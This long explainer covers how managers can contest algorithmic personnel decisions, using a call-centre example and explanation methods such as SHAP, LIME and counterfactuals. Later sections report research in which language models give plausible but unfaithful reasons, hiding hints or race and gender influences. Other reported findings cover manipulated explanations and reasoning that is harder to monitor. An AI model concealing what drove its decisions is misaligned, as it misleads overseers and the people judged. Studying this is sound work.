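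Extra facts help only if the person using them can tell which ones are relevant. *Man and machine* (2026), a paper on AI and judicial decisions, describes a study of 62 judges. Researchers took a model that predicted the judges' decisions and added details from case reports, such as homelessness and aggravating circumstances. The added details improved the model's predictions for the better-performing judges and worsened them for the others. This suggests that good judges pick out the relevant details, though the sample is small. A team leader may likewise give too much weight to a vivid memory of one call. The principle of total evidence also covers facts that count against the agent, so a manager who collects only favourable facts is not following it.

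### When the employer's own standards are at fault

Freiesleben and colleagues hold the employer to its own norms and deliberately leave ethical objections aside. A decision could therefore pass all their tests and still be one the employer should not make.

One obvious ground for overturning a decision is that it relied on an inadmissible factor, meaning one that must not count however well it predicts. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, an applicant with bipolar disorder whose rejection for low-skilled service jobs led to a discrimination lawsuit over personality tests. In their analysis, Behm must show that a better test result would have got him an interview, but that is not enough. He must also show that his condition caused the bad result and that it was irrelevant to the work. He had reports from earlier jobs to support the last point. Another applicant with the same test result but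 no such reports might have no case.

None of the call centre's three features is inadmissible on its face. But suppose all 11 absences were genuine and eight were for treatment of a disability. Leaving out those eight gives the same 0.55 as before, although the record is now true and the model may be accurate. The evidence must then show why the employer is not allowed to count those days. The agent will probably have to supply it, since a team leader may have no right to know the reason for an absence.

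Huang and Grote point out that changing an applicant's race alone, or sex alone, might leave a rejection in place, while changing both would reverse it. Ruling out discrimination by this method requires testing every combination, which takes 31 tests for five yes-or-no attributes.

A decision may also rest on a poor stand-in for performance. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) calls this a proxy-construct mismatch and gives the example of a hospital that uses readmissions to measure quality of care. If the call centre's labels came from supervisors' old ratings, those ratings would be another example. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) warns that standard evaluations can validate a model that predicts the stand-in accurately but is invalid for what people meant to predict. Comparing 20 models would not reveal the mismatch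 either, because all 20 would have learned from the same ratings.

The evidence for this ground is a validation study, which compares the scores with an independent measure of the work. Such studies seem to be rare. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) cites an investigation of 18 vendors of pre-employment tests, which found that only one had published any validation studies. It also notes that employers never observe how rejected applicants would have performed. A team leader can at least ask where the labels came from.

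Finally, the threshold may be badly chosen. If p is well calibrated, the employer should let an agent go only when the expected harm of keeping a weak agent exceeds the expected harm of losing a good one. For this agent, the odds of low performance are about 2.1 to 1 (0.68/0.32). An employer that regards losing a good agent as more than 2.1 times as bad as keeping a weak one should renew, and should set its threshold above 0.68. A manager could support this argument with recruitment and training costs, though those leave out the harm to the agent. Because the threshold applies to everyone, a collective challenge would suit this ground better.

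Huang and Grote treat poor stand-ins as a question of whether anyone is justified in using the model at all, separate from contesting one decision. They say developers and the organisations that use a model must show that it is reliable, while the individual must find the error in a particular decision. This division is sensible for someone outside the organisation. But a team leader who has good reason to think the labels are bad can hardly ignore that when deciding about one agent, even if fixing them is up to head office.

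### Enough for a review, enough for a reversal

Huang and Grote distinguish two standards of evidence. Evidence meets the triggering standard if it shows a serious enough possibility of error to warrant a review of the decision. It meets the overturn standard if it is enough to justify reversing the decision. Huang and Grote use the triggering standard in their account of contestability, whereas Freiesleben and colleagues look for evidence that would justify reversal. The next table applies both standards to the call centre.

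| Ground | Enough to start a review | Enough to change the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong input value | Shift records do not match the 11 days of absence | The true figure is 3 days, which gives p = 0.55 |
| Disagreement among equally accurate models | 7 of 20 models do not flag the agent | Nothing by itself, unless the employer has a rule that doubt favours the worker |
| Overlooked fact | The agent handles complaints and the model has no such feature | 9.4 minutes is normal for complaints, and similar agents have done well |
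| Inadmissible factor | Some absences may relate to a disability | The employer may not count them, and without them p falls below 0.60 |
| Poor stand-in for performance | The labels are old supervisors' ratings | The ratings do not match independent measures of the work |
| Badly chosen threshold | Nobody can say why it is 0.60 | The employer's own view of the two mistakes implies a threshold above 0.68 |

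The distinction means that managers don't have to prove an error before anyone will investigate it. The team leader can compare the absences with the shift records in a few minutes, but only the provider can train 20 models or look up how earlier complaint handlers turned out. If the employer demanded proof before asking the provider, managers couldn't use most of these grounds. Requiring less evidence for a review does, however, create more work for reviewers.

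An employer also has to say in advance what would change a decision. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) lists five ways in which contesting fails: no explanation, an explanation without evidence to test it, evidence with nowhere to take it, an appeal without standards, and a successful appeal that corrects nothing. In an appeal without standards, the reviewer can reject any argument for any reason. A team leader who proves that the recorded absences were wrong could still be told that head office has "taken everything into account".

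Stewart also analysed 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions. Among those with a final outcome, claimants who got at least partial access to evidence succeeded in 101 of 109 cases, and those without access in 1 of 11. This contrast is less informative than it looks because Stewart coded all the cases alone, the group without access is very small, and people with weak cases may never get to court. In borderline cases, Stewart counted claimants as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, so the measure of access partly reflects how strong the case was. Stewart accepts that selection effects almost certainly explain some of the association and does not argue that access causes success.

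### What changes when a manager contests

When software decides alone, a fault in the model directly affects the decision. Huang and Grote leave out human decision-makers because a decision-maker may misuse a good prediction or compensate for a bad one, and the person affected would then have to understand how the decision-maker used the recommendation.

In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) tested how much arbitrary differences between models affect human decisions, using a field experiment with 19,545 applications to a selective American university. Two similarly accurate models gave 73.2% of applicants different scores on a scale of one to ten, and the researchers randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers saw. Where the models disagreed, showing the higher score raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points,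 which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. But only about 4% of these applicants were admitted, and the margin of error includes an effect of about one percentage point, which would mean a quarter more admissions.

Unlike the team leader, the officers also had essays and recommendation letters to read, and the university used the score as a rough guide to where they should focus, with no threshold and no recommendation to reject. A team leader who sees "do not renew" and little else has much less to weigh against the model's choice. The experiment shows that people can compensate for a model's arbitrariness when they have plenty of other material, but an employer should not assume that requiring a manager's signature is enough to achieve this.

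The manager's position also changes the burden of proof. An affected person usually argues against a decision that the organisation has already made and may want to defend. The team leader is still deciding, so an unanswered question about the record is a reason to wait, even if it would not be enough to reverse a finished decision. The team leader also has easier access to shift records and colleagues' handling times than the agent, though the agent knows more about the reasons for an absence.

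Freiesleben and colleagues assume that the person contesting a decision and the person making it both want it to be correct, while Huang and Grote assume that their interests conflict. A manager may be in either situation. The employer presumably wants to keep good agents, so it should welcome evidence that this one is good. But head office may have chosen the threshold to cut staff, and a manager who keeps questioning it may get a worse appraisal as a result. The manager may also want to keep a friend or get rid of someone who complains. The agent therefore needs to be able to contest the manager's reasons too, and can do so only if the manager writes down the ground and the evidence for accepting the recommendation as well as for rejecting it.

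## What feature attributions and counterfactuals can show

Programs that explain a model's output mostly produce feature attributions, like the bars on the engineer's chart, or counterfactual explanations. A provider can add either to a finished model, because the program only needs to feed inputs to the model and record its outputs.

The program can therefore use only the model's own features. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, give the example of a diagnostic model trained on data such as age and blood pressure. If smoking causes the disease but isn't in the data, the explanation may point to age. At the call centre, no program of this kind can detect that eight of the agent's 11 days of absence are recording errors, or that the agent handles complaints. Such a program can still help the team leader decide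 where to look, and how much it helps depends on how it calculates its numbers.

### LIME and Shapley values

LIME, a widely used method described in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), imitates a complicated model with a simple one that only has to be accurate near the case in question. It generates many variants of the case (5,000 in one of the paper's examples) and runs the model on each. It gives closer variants more weight, using the formula exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the variant's distance from the real case and σ is a width that someone has to choose. It then fits a linear formula with a limited number of features to the model's outputs, and the coefficients of that formula are the explanation.

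For the call centre's agent, with a small σ, each extra minute per call raises the estimated probability of low performance by about 0.087, each extra day of absence raises it by 0.015, and each extra quality point lowers it by 0.011. These are slopes, so they hold only for small changes. LIME relies on the model being close to a straight line around the case. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that if the model isn't, there may be no faithful explanation, and they suggest measuring how well the formula fits and showing the user the result.

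Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players who produced it. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, apply them to models under the name SHAP. The method starts from the average output and puts in the person's real values one feature at a time, noting how much the output changes. Because that change can depend on which features are already in, the method averages over every possible order. If F is the set of all features, the contribution of feature i is

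φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of the other features, and f(S) is the expected output when only the features in S have the person's real values. The contributions add up to the difference between the person's output and the average output. Lundberg and Lee prove that only one way of dividing this difference gives missing features a contribution of zero and never lowers a feature's contribution when the model comes to depend on it more.

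For a weighted sum such as the call centre's z, the order makes no difference, because each contribution is the feature's weight times its distance from the average. The table compares the agent with the average for the team leader's own team, most of whom take ordinary calls.

| Feature | Recorded value | Team average | Contribution to z | Recommendation changes at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handling time | 9.4 minutes | 7.1 minutes | 0.92 | 8.5 minutes |
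| Absence | 11 days | 4 days | 0.49 | 6 days |
| Quality score | 82 points | 85 points | 0.15 | 89 points |

An average member of the team has a z of −0.81, and the three contributions raise it by 1.56 to the agent's 0.75. On the probability scale, the size of each contribution depends on the order in which the factors are added. Absence adds 11.3 percentage points if it is added first and 11.8 if it is added right after handling time. Averaged over all six orders, handling time accounts for 22.2 points of the rise from 30.8% to 67.9%, absence for 11.5 and quality for 3.4.

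The usual way of computing Shapley values also assumes that the features are independent. To leave a feature out, the program replaces its value with values from other agents, so it may combine nine-minute calls with a quality score that no agent with such long calls has ever had. The model's output for that imaginary agent still affects the explanation.

### Counterfactual search and anchors

The last column of the table contains three counterfactual explanations. Other things equal, the system would recommend renewal if the agent's calls averaged 8.5 minutes, if the agent had 6 days of absence, or if the quality score were 89. With a formula this simple, anyone can find these values by setting p to the threshold of 0.60 and solving, but for a complicated model, a program has to search for them.

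Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, propose a search for the changed inputs x′ that make this quantity as small as possible:

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The squared term is large when the output misses the target y′, and d measures how far the changed inputs x′ are from the real inputs x. The program keeps raising λ until the output is close enough to the target. To calculate d, Wachter and colleagues divide each feature's change by the amount that feature typically varies between people, then add up the results. This favours explanations that change only one or two features.

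The choice of distance function d determines which counterfactual people receive. Wachter and colleagues tried several distance functions on a model that predicts law students' grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race. With an unweighted distance, one student with a grade average of 2.7 would have needed an impossible 8.4 to get an average prediction. With the weighted distance, the counterfactual kept the student's grade average the same and raised the exam score from 18.3 to 34.9.

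Under the weighted distance, the nearest counterfactual can change even when the agent and the model stay the same, because it depends on how much agents typically vary on each measure. Suppose that agents' handling times typically vary by 1 minute, absences by 3 days and quality scores by 5 points. The nearest counterfactual is then 8.5 minutes per call. If absences vary by 6 days after a bad flu season, the nearest counterfactual becomes 6 days of absence.

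An anchor is a rule that is nearly always enough to keep the model's output the same. *MAnchors* (2025) defines it in terms of precision, the share of cases fitting the rule that get the same output, and coverage, the share of all cases that fit the rule. The program looks for the rule with the widest coverage among those that are precise enough. Testing every rule would take too long, so the program samples cases and chooses which rule to test next much as a gambler chooses among slot machines, as *Explainable Activity Recognition for Smart Home Systems* (2021) explains.

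One anchor for the agent is "at least 9 minutes per call, at least 10 days of absence and a quality score of 84 or less". Every agent who fits that rule gets "do not renew", so its precision is 100%. Anchors don't assign a number to each feature, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out, so the team leader couldn't tell from this one that handling time counted most. Anchors also tend to work badly in close cases, because near the decision boundary the rules can become complicated or cover very few cases, as *Interpretable machine learning for finding intermediate-mass black holes* (2023) warns.

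### Using the figures to find an error

All the numbers in the table are correct, but they don't show either problem with the agent's record. With the true figure of 3 days, absence would contribute −0.07 to z instead of 0.49. The handling time of 9.4 minutes is accurate, but compared with the 9.6-minute average for other complaint handlers, it would contribute −0.08 instead of 0.92. The two features that make the agent look worst would then both count slightly in the agent's favour.

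The figures do help the manager decide what to check. Handling time makes a large contribution, so the manager has reason to ask why this agent's calls take so long, which the complaints queue explains. The counterfactual for absence shows that an error of five days would change the recommendation, so the manager also has reason to compare the absence record with the shift records.

Attributions can also draw attention away from an error. Suppose the absences were recorded correctly but the quality score should have been 90, not 82. Quality contributes only 0.15, so a team leader who starts with the largest contributions may never check it. Yet the correct score would lower p to 0.59 and change the recommendation. A contribution depends on how far the recorded value is from the average, and a wrong value can easily be close to average. The values at which the recommendation changes are therefore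 a better guide to errors than the contributions.

If a model has 200 features, an attribution chart might show only the top ten. When call type isn't on the chart, the team leader can't tell whether it is missing from the model or ranked too low to appear. A complete list of the inputs would settle this, and producing one doesn't require an attribution method.

Wachter and colleagues defend counterfactuals partly as a way to help people check their data for errors. Their weighted distance suits this purpose because it favors changing a single entry, and so identifies one entry that, if wrong, could account for the outcome. An agent who missed three days and is told that missing only six would have changed the outcome will notice the error at once. But an agent whose counterfactual mentions only 8.5 minutes per call will learn nothing about the absences. Huang and Grote object that data errors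 tend to be random, so the counterfactual someone receives may not concern the entry that is wrong. They therefore prefer to show people the whole record.

The other arguments for counterfactuals are stronger. Even the small neural network that Wachter and colleagues trained on the law students had 941 weights, which would mean nothing to most people, whereas almost anyone can understand a sentence about an exam score. A counterfactual also reveals little about the model, so companies have less reason to refuse to provide one. These are good reasons to give counterfactuals to the agent, but weaker reasons to give the team leader nothing else.

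### Explanations that contradict common sense

An explanation that looks absurd does not prove that the decision is wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a decision tree on German credit data and found a rejected applicant whom it would have accepted if they had asked for slightly more money, 1,382 instead of 1,344. LIME also gave the size of the loan a positive weight. Most people would expect a larger loan to be harder to get, so the model seems to have made a mistake.

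Freiesleben and colleagues prove that such a clash, even when the intuition is right, shows only that there is an error somewhere near the case. Suppose the call centre had a more complicated model that recommended against an agent with 11 days of absence and in favour of an otherwise identical agent with 12. If the two deserve the same decision, one of the recommendations is wrong. It could be the one for 11 days, but the model could also be right about 11 days and too lenient at 12, in which case the recommendation against the first agent is correct.

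A clash with LIME shows even less, because the model's estimates can be wrong without any decision being wrong. In one of their counterexamples, the true probability equals a feature x that runs from 0 to 1, while the model's estimate rises to 1 at x = 0.5 and then falls as 2 − 2x. For a person at x = 0.6, LIME correctly shows that the estimate falls as x rises, although the true probability rises. The decision is still correct, because the estimate of 0.8 and the true probability of 0.6 are both above their threshold of 0.5.

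The credit example is extreme. Freiesleben and colleagues set no limit on the tree's depth, and it classified 68% of the test cases correctly. Approving everyone would have done slightly better, since 70% of the applicants in the data were good risks. They also picked the rejected applicant with the closest counterfactual. Obvious clashes are presumably rarer in models that an employer would have reason to buy. When one appears, the provider can test neighbouring cases to locate the error.

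### Many true counterfactuals for one agent

Of the three kinds of fault Huang and Grote consider, counterfactuals expose some much better than others, and they work best for discrimination. If a rejected applicant would have got an interview had they been white, with everything else the same, that fact alone may be enough to contest the decision. Wachter and colleagues list results from the law-school model for two black students, and the counterfactuals for both included a change of race. But Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is no evidence that race was irrelevant, because it describes only some of the facts on which the decision depended.

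Counterfactuals are less useful when a model is accurate in general but fails for one person. For the vegan patient with thalassemia, the counterfactual "if you were not vegan" shows the pattern the model relied on, but not why it fails for him. When the data contain an error, counterfactuals help only if they mention the wrong entry.

This difficulty arises because many counterfactuals are true at once. The agent would get a renewal with 8.5 minutes per call, with 6 days of absence, or with 89 points, but also with 9.0 minutes and 8 days, or with 8.8 minutes and 9 days. Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person in the German credit data, which has 20 features.

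Huang and Grote imagine a rejected applicant, Kenji, for whom the smallest change that would have got him the job is one more year of experience. He would also have got the job if he were white. They argue that he may rely on the second fact even though it doesn't describe the smallest change, because any measure of "smallest" is open to dispute.

A tool designed for recourse would probably omit the counterfactual Kenji needs. Such tools sensibly leave out whatever a person can't change, including race and past absences, so the agent would get advice about shorter calls but no hint of the false entry. A decision-maker with something to hide could also deliberately select true counterfactuals that are useless for contesting the decision. Huang and Grote call this "explanation hacking", a term they borrow from Sullivan and Kasirzadeh.

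Their remedy is to let the person contesting the decision run several of their own queries on the model, which closely resembles the what-if access that Freiesleben and colleagues propose. A query can test a suspicion about the absence record, but no query would help with the complaints queue, because the model has no field for it.

Repeated queries put privacy at risk, because someone with enough answers could reconstruct the model or infer sensitive information. The call centre's formula has only an intercept and three weights, so four well-chosen queries that return the exact probability would reveal all of it. Huang and Grote therefore accept a limit on the number of queries, though a limit also makes people less likely to find what they need. People then have to decide whether to test their most plausible suspicions first or spread their questions across different kinds of fault.

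Choosing good questions takes expertise too. Huang and Grote compare the person contesting a decision to a patient with an unexplained headache, who knows more about their own life than the doctor does but doesn't know which parts of it matter. They suggest providing case workers with legal, statistical and subject knowledge, but admit that an organisation may reasonably object to the expense.

Both drawbacks are smaller when a manager asks the questions, since the manager knows the work and owes the employer confidentiality. But a manager may try one value after another until the system favours a friend. An employer could deal with this fairly easily by logging the queries and requiring evidence for any value the manager wants to correct.

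### Disagreement between methods

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 21 had often seen different methods give conflicting explanations of the same output. Explanations counted as conflicting if they had different top features, ranked the top features differently, or differed on whether a feature counted for or against the outcome.

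The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. One dataset contained the records of criminal defendants and had only seven features. For a neural network trained on it, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods produced negatively correlated rankings for some defendants, so features near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. The methods generally disagreed more on data with more features, and they disagreed at least as much for neural networks as for logistic regression.

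Krishna and colleagues also showed pairs of explanations to 25 people from universities and companies, most of whom had used such methods in their work, and asked which they would rely on when the two conflicted. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or didn't know how to decide. A team leader is unlikely to be better at choosing between two conflicting explanations.

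Attribution methods can give different results for the same case without any of them being wrong. According to *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022), eight popular methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, approximate the model near the case but use different definitions of "near" and different measures of error. At the call centre, LIME's coefficients describe how small changes to the agent's figures would affect the model's output, while the Shapley values describe how the agent differs from an average colleague. A manager who receives either explanation needs to be told which kind it is.

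The freedom to choose how a decision is explained matters more when the people involved want different things. Bordt and colleagues point out that whoever supplies the explanation chooses the method, its settings, the exact model and the comparison group. In one of their tests, two models agreed on 94% of their predictions, yet their Shapley values could differ considerably even for a person about whom both made the same prediction.

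Changing only the comparison group can reverse the effect of handling time in the agent's explanation. Against the company-wide average, handling time makes up 67% of the gap. Against the agent's own team it makes up 59%, and against other complaint handlers it counts slightly in the agent's favour. All three are correct Shapley calculations, so an employer defending the recommendation could present the company-wide figure without saying anything false.

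A dishonest provider can also manipulate explanations. Several methods test the model on made-up people who resemble nobody in the real data, so the provider can change the explanations by altering how the model treats these made-up people, without changing any real decisions. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, cite further work in which researchers developed models whose explanations always look harmless, and note that explanations are hard to audit afterwards.

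Bordt and colleagues conclude that explanations added to a finished model are unsuitable when the supplier and the recipient have opposing interests. They argue that an outside examiner who is allowed to query the system should ignore the explanations and test the system directly. They make an exception for people who share a goal, such as engineers looking for a fault.

A manager can therefore reasonably start with the chart when the employer wants the right answer, but it is poor evidence that the recommendation is sound when head office wants to cut staff. An employer could reduce the problem by setting the method and comparison group for every case in advance, with the works council's agreement if there is one.

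### Models simple enough to read

Günther and colleagues attribute these problems more to the models than to the explanation methods. They call an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model would treat other cases more than the output alone does. They prove that Shapley values and anchors are not informative about decision trees of unlimited depth, and that counterfactuals are not informative about smooth functions in general. The same methods become informative if the tree is shallow or there is a limit on how steeply the output can change. The results hold for any finite number of explanations, so collecting more of them doesn't solve the problem.

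A team leader who knows that the call centre's model is a weighted sum can infer from the 8.5-minute counterfactual that 8.4 minutes, or 7, would also lead to renewal. The leader can also work out the weights from the table, since a contribution of 0.92 for 2.3 extra minutes means 0.4 per minute. Someone who knows nothing about the model can't safely draw any conclusion about 8.4 minutes. These theorems cover every function the model could be, and most trained models are probably better behaved than the worst of those functions. Günther and colleagues suggest that providers supply evidence of the model's stability along with the explanation.

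The more direct solution is to use a model that people can read. Lundberg and Lee, who developed SHAP for complicated models, write that "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself". Günther and colleagues also cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who in 2019 called for an end to after-the-fact explanations because they can mislead. With the call centre's formula and the team averages, a team leader could work out every figure in the table, recalculate with 3 days of absence without asking permission, and see that the formula has no term for call type. The provider would also have no separate explanation to manipulate.

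Complicated models are often more accurate on large datasets, according to Lundberg and Lee, and this is the usual objection to using simple ones. But in the German credit data, Freiesleben and colleagues found that a tree with at most three levels of questions got 73% of cases right, while an unlimited tree got 68%. They tested on 200 people and deliberately overgrew the unlimited tree, so the result shows only that extra complexity doesn't guarantee extra accuracy. An employer can ask the provider to build a simple model from the same data and report how much accuracy it loses. If the loss is very small, as seems quite likely with three features, the complicated model is hard to justify for decisions that managers are supposed to check.

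Simple models have not been thoroughly tested in disputes. Bordt and colleagues expect them to be harder to manipulate but knew of no research on the question, and Krishna and colleagues cite an experiment in which supposedly interpretable models made people worse at detecting mistakes. A model also has to be short to be readable. Ribeiro and colleagues note that people can't be expected to follow a prediction that depends on hundreds of features, even if they can inspect every weight.

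## Reasons written by language models

A language model has billions of weights and no fixed list of features, so nobody can read it the way a team leader can read the call centre's formula. But when someone asks why it ranked one applicant above another, it can give its reasons in ordinary prose within seconds, and they are usually sensible.

A language model writes by calculating how likely each possible next word is, given the text so far, then choosing one and repeating. To screen applicants, an employer gives the model a text containing instructions, a job description and a résumé, and the model continues it with a verdict. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) compares six forms of verdict, including a yes or no, a score out of 100, a checklist of qualifications and a ranking of four applicants. Drafting an appraisal works the same way, with call transcripts or a staff file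 in place of the résumé.

A language model generates its reasons as text, in the same way it generates the score. If the score comes first, the reasons that follow can't have produced it. If the reasons come first, the score can depend on them, but it can also depend directly on anything else in the text, such as the applicant's name. Many recent models also write a long chain of thought, or rough working, before they answer, and the software often hides it from the user.

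### Testing whether the reasons are faithful

An explanation is faithful if it reports what produced the output. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) uses "rationalization bias" to mean the systematic tendency to produce plausible but unfaithful reasons. A faithful explanation can still contain false information. If a model relies on a false absence record and its explanation cites that record, the explanation is faithful, but the decision about the worker is still based on a false record.

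Researchers test faithfulness by changing one thing in the input, such as a name, a hint or an irrelevant fact. If the output changes, they check whether the stated reasons mention what they changed.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes two well-known early results. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues added biasing features to questions, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The models' answers shifted, but their written reasoning didn't mention the cause. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave six kinds of hint to two models that write out a chain of thought. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

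Young then gave the same six kinds of hint to 12 openly available models, using 498 multiple-choice questions. The rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. When the hint was a user suggesting an answer, the average rate was 53.9%. A manager who types "I doubt this one is any good" before asking for an assessment gives this kind of hint. The rates are approximate because three ways of classifying the same responses gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

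Language models disclose what influenced them more often in their hidden reasoning than in their answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced one of 12 models. In 55.4% of them, only the hidden reasoning acknowledged the hint, and in 11.8% neither the reasoning nor the answer did. The answer, which is normally all a manager sees, therefore mentioned the hint in only about a third of cases.

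### Hiring and appraisal

Experiments with résumés, which are less artificial than hints in exam questions, have found similar omissions. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked models whether to interview applicants and varied only the signals of race and gender. Instructions not to discriminate worked well in simple tests, but adding realistic details, such as a company description or an order to accept only the top 10%, produced gaps of up to 12 percentage points in interview rates, in favour of Black and female applicants. For 63 résumés, one model's decision changed with the applicant's apparent race or gender, but its reasoning never mentioned either.

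*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automated the search for such omissions. Its program proposes factors that might matter, writes two versions of each application that differ in one factor, and compares the decisions. It reports a factor if the decisions shift significantly in one direction and, in pairs where the decision changed, no more than 30% of the responses cite that factor as a reason. Across 1,336 pairs of résumés and job descriptions, it found such effects for gender in five of seven models and for Black-sounding names in five. Most of the shifts were 3 to 5 percentage points. One model also favoured Spanish speakers for a job whose description mentioned no languages.

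In a loan application from the same research, adding one sentence about the applicant's religion changed the decision. The model described the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other. Either explanation would have satisfied a reader who saw only one version. But the models did cite many other influential factors, such as international experience, so their reasons were incomplete but still had some value.

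The experiment closest to the call centre case tested quality scoring itself. In *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*, Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had 18 models mark 3,000 real calls by answering yes-or-no questions, such as whether the agent acknowledged the customer's concern. They then changed details that should not affect the marking and counted how often the answers flipped. Information about the agent's past performance had the largest effect, flipping up to 16.4% of answers about calls with the same content. As defined, this rate also includes any answers that would have flipped on a second run with nothing changed. Still, an agent with a bad history could get a worse mark for the same call, and that mark would then be added to the agent's history.

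### When written reasons are informative

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested explanations by whether they help an observer predict the model's behaviour. In one of their seven datasets, a model reads an employee's profile, judges whether the employee is likely to leave, and explains why. A second model then predicts the first one's judgement of another employee, whose profile differs in at most two features. It predicts once without the explanation and once with it. The measure is the share of the second model's errors that the explanation removes:

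gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, for example, the gain is 0.06/0.20, or 30%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, the gains ranged from 11% to 37%, so the explanations did contain information. However, 5% to 15% of them were "highly misleading", meaning all five predicting models got the answer wrong when they had the explanation.

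When Mayne and colleagues replaced a model's explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer, the gain fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from having a sensible explanation of the case, whichever model wrote it. A model's own explanation still helped slightly more in every family of models, which suggests that models have some access to how they reach their answers.

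Written reasoning is probably more faithful on hard problems, where a model has to write down intermediate results to use them. Karvonen and Marks suggest that résumé screening is different because a plausible justification is easy to produce afterwards, so the reasoning can leave out what influenced the decision. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint that influenced the answer. This is a fair objection to treating every omission as a falsehood, since a model swayed by a name may also have used the qualifications it cites. But if the employer must not use the omitted factor, the manager needs to know about that omission most.

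Most of these experiments used models that have since been replaced, and newer models may be harder to check. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all disclosed that the written reasoning of their most advanced models is becoming harder to monitor. The paper proposes five indicators that developers should publish, including faithfulness, and finds that none of the three companies reports all five.

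### Translating a model's internal activity

Another approach is to examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text, instead of what it writes. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) introduced a method that trains two language models together. One turns an activation into a short English description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. A description scores higher when the reconstruction is closer to the original activation.

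Descriptions of a model's activations can reveal things that the model does not report when asked. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested such descriptions on essays by people with nine native languages and on blog posts by people of different ages. A small model was asked to identify the writer's native language or age, with the question worded in 32 ways. For almost every wording, it did better when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the original text. An auditor might use such descriptions to check whether a screening model's activations encode an applicant's age.

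A model can register a trait without using it, though. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that training grades the descriptions on how well the model's activations can be reconstructed from them, which doesn't require them to explain the answer. According to *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, the descriptions can also contain false claims and vary with the model layer the tool reads. So by late 2026, these tools could suggest what to investigate but could not confirm the reason for an answer. They also need access to activations, which an employer that rents a model over the internet normally doesn't have.

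### Checks that need no view inside the model

A manager can learn a good deal from the model's inputs and outputs alone. The most basic check is to read everything the model received, including the instructions. The experiments above showed that a line about last year's scores or an instruction to pick the top 10% can change the verdict, and the printed reasons may leave this out.

The manager also needs to know which model, and which version of it, produced the text. In *AutoScreen-FW* (2026), three models gave differing final judgements on 39% of résumés. The same score can also mean different things from different models. Roy and colleagues found that the score that best separated each model's own "shortlist" and "reject" decisions was 53 for one model and 73 for another, so a score of 60 would suggest shortlisting from the first and rejection from the second. An update can matter as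 much as a change of supplier, because further training alters how a model treats applicants. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026) found small demographic effects in models trained only on ordinary text and much larger ones after further training to follow instructions and human norms.

Every factual claim should come with a quotation that the manager or a simple program can look up in the file. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, had small models choose between possible answers to quiz questions and say what was missing from a rejected one. In about 32% of the specific complaints, the "missing" fact was in the text. Models also fail to notice missing evidence. When Roy and colleagues deleted the evidence for three required qualifications from résumés, the models noted between 26% and 87% of the deletions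 in their checklists, depending on the model.

Running the same case several times shows whether the verdict is stable. If the model compares people, the manager should also change the order in which they appear. All four models that Roy and colleagues tested chose the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second, and two of them chose it less than half the time when it came first. Chen and Xiao (2026) found in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* that decisions can also change with wording and layout when the qualifications stay the same. But a stable answer may be wrong. One model that Roy and colleagues tested still shortlisted a software engineer on every run after they removed three required qualifications.

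The most informative check is to remove or correct the fact cited in the explanation and run the case again. If the verdict stays the same, that fact was probably not decisive, though the other facts may have been enough without it. If the verdict changes, the manager should also try an irrelevant edit of similar length, because any edit can affect a model's output. Rastogi tested adding a fact that a model had identified as missing. In one group of three models, this changed the choice more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did, but a second group showed no clear difference.

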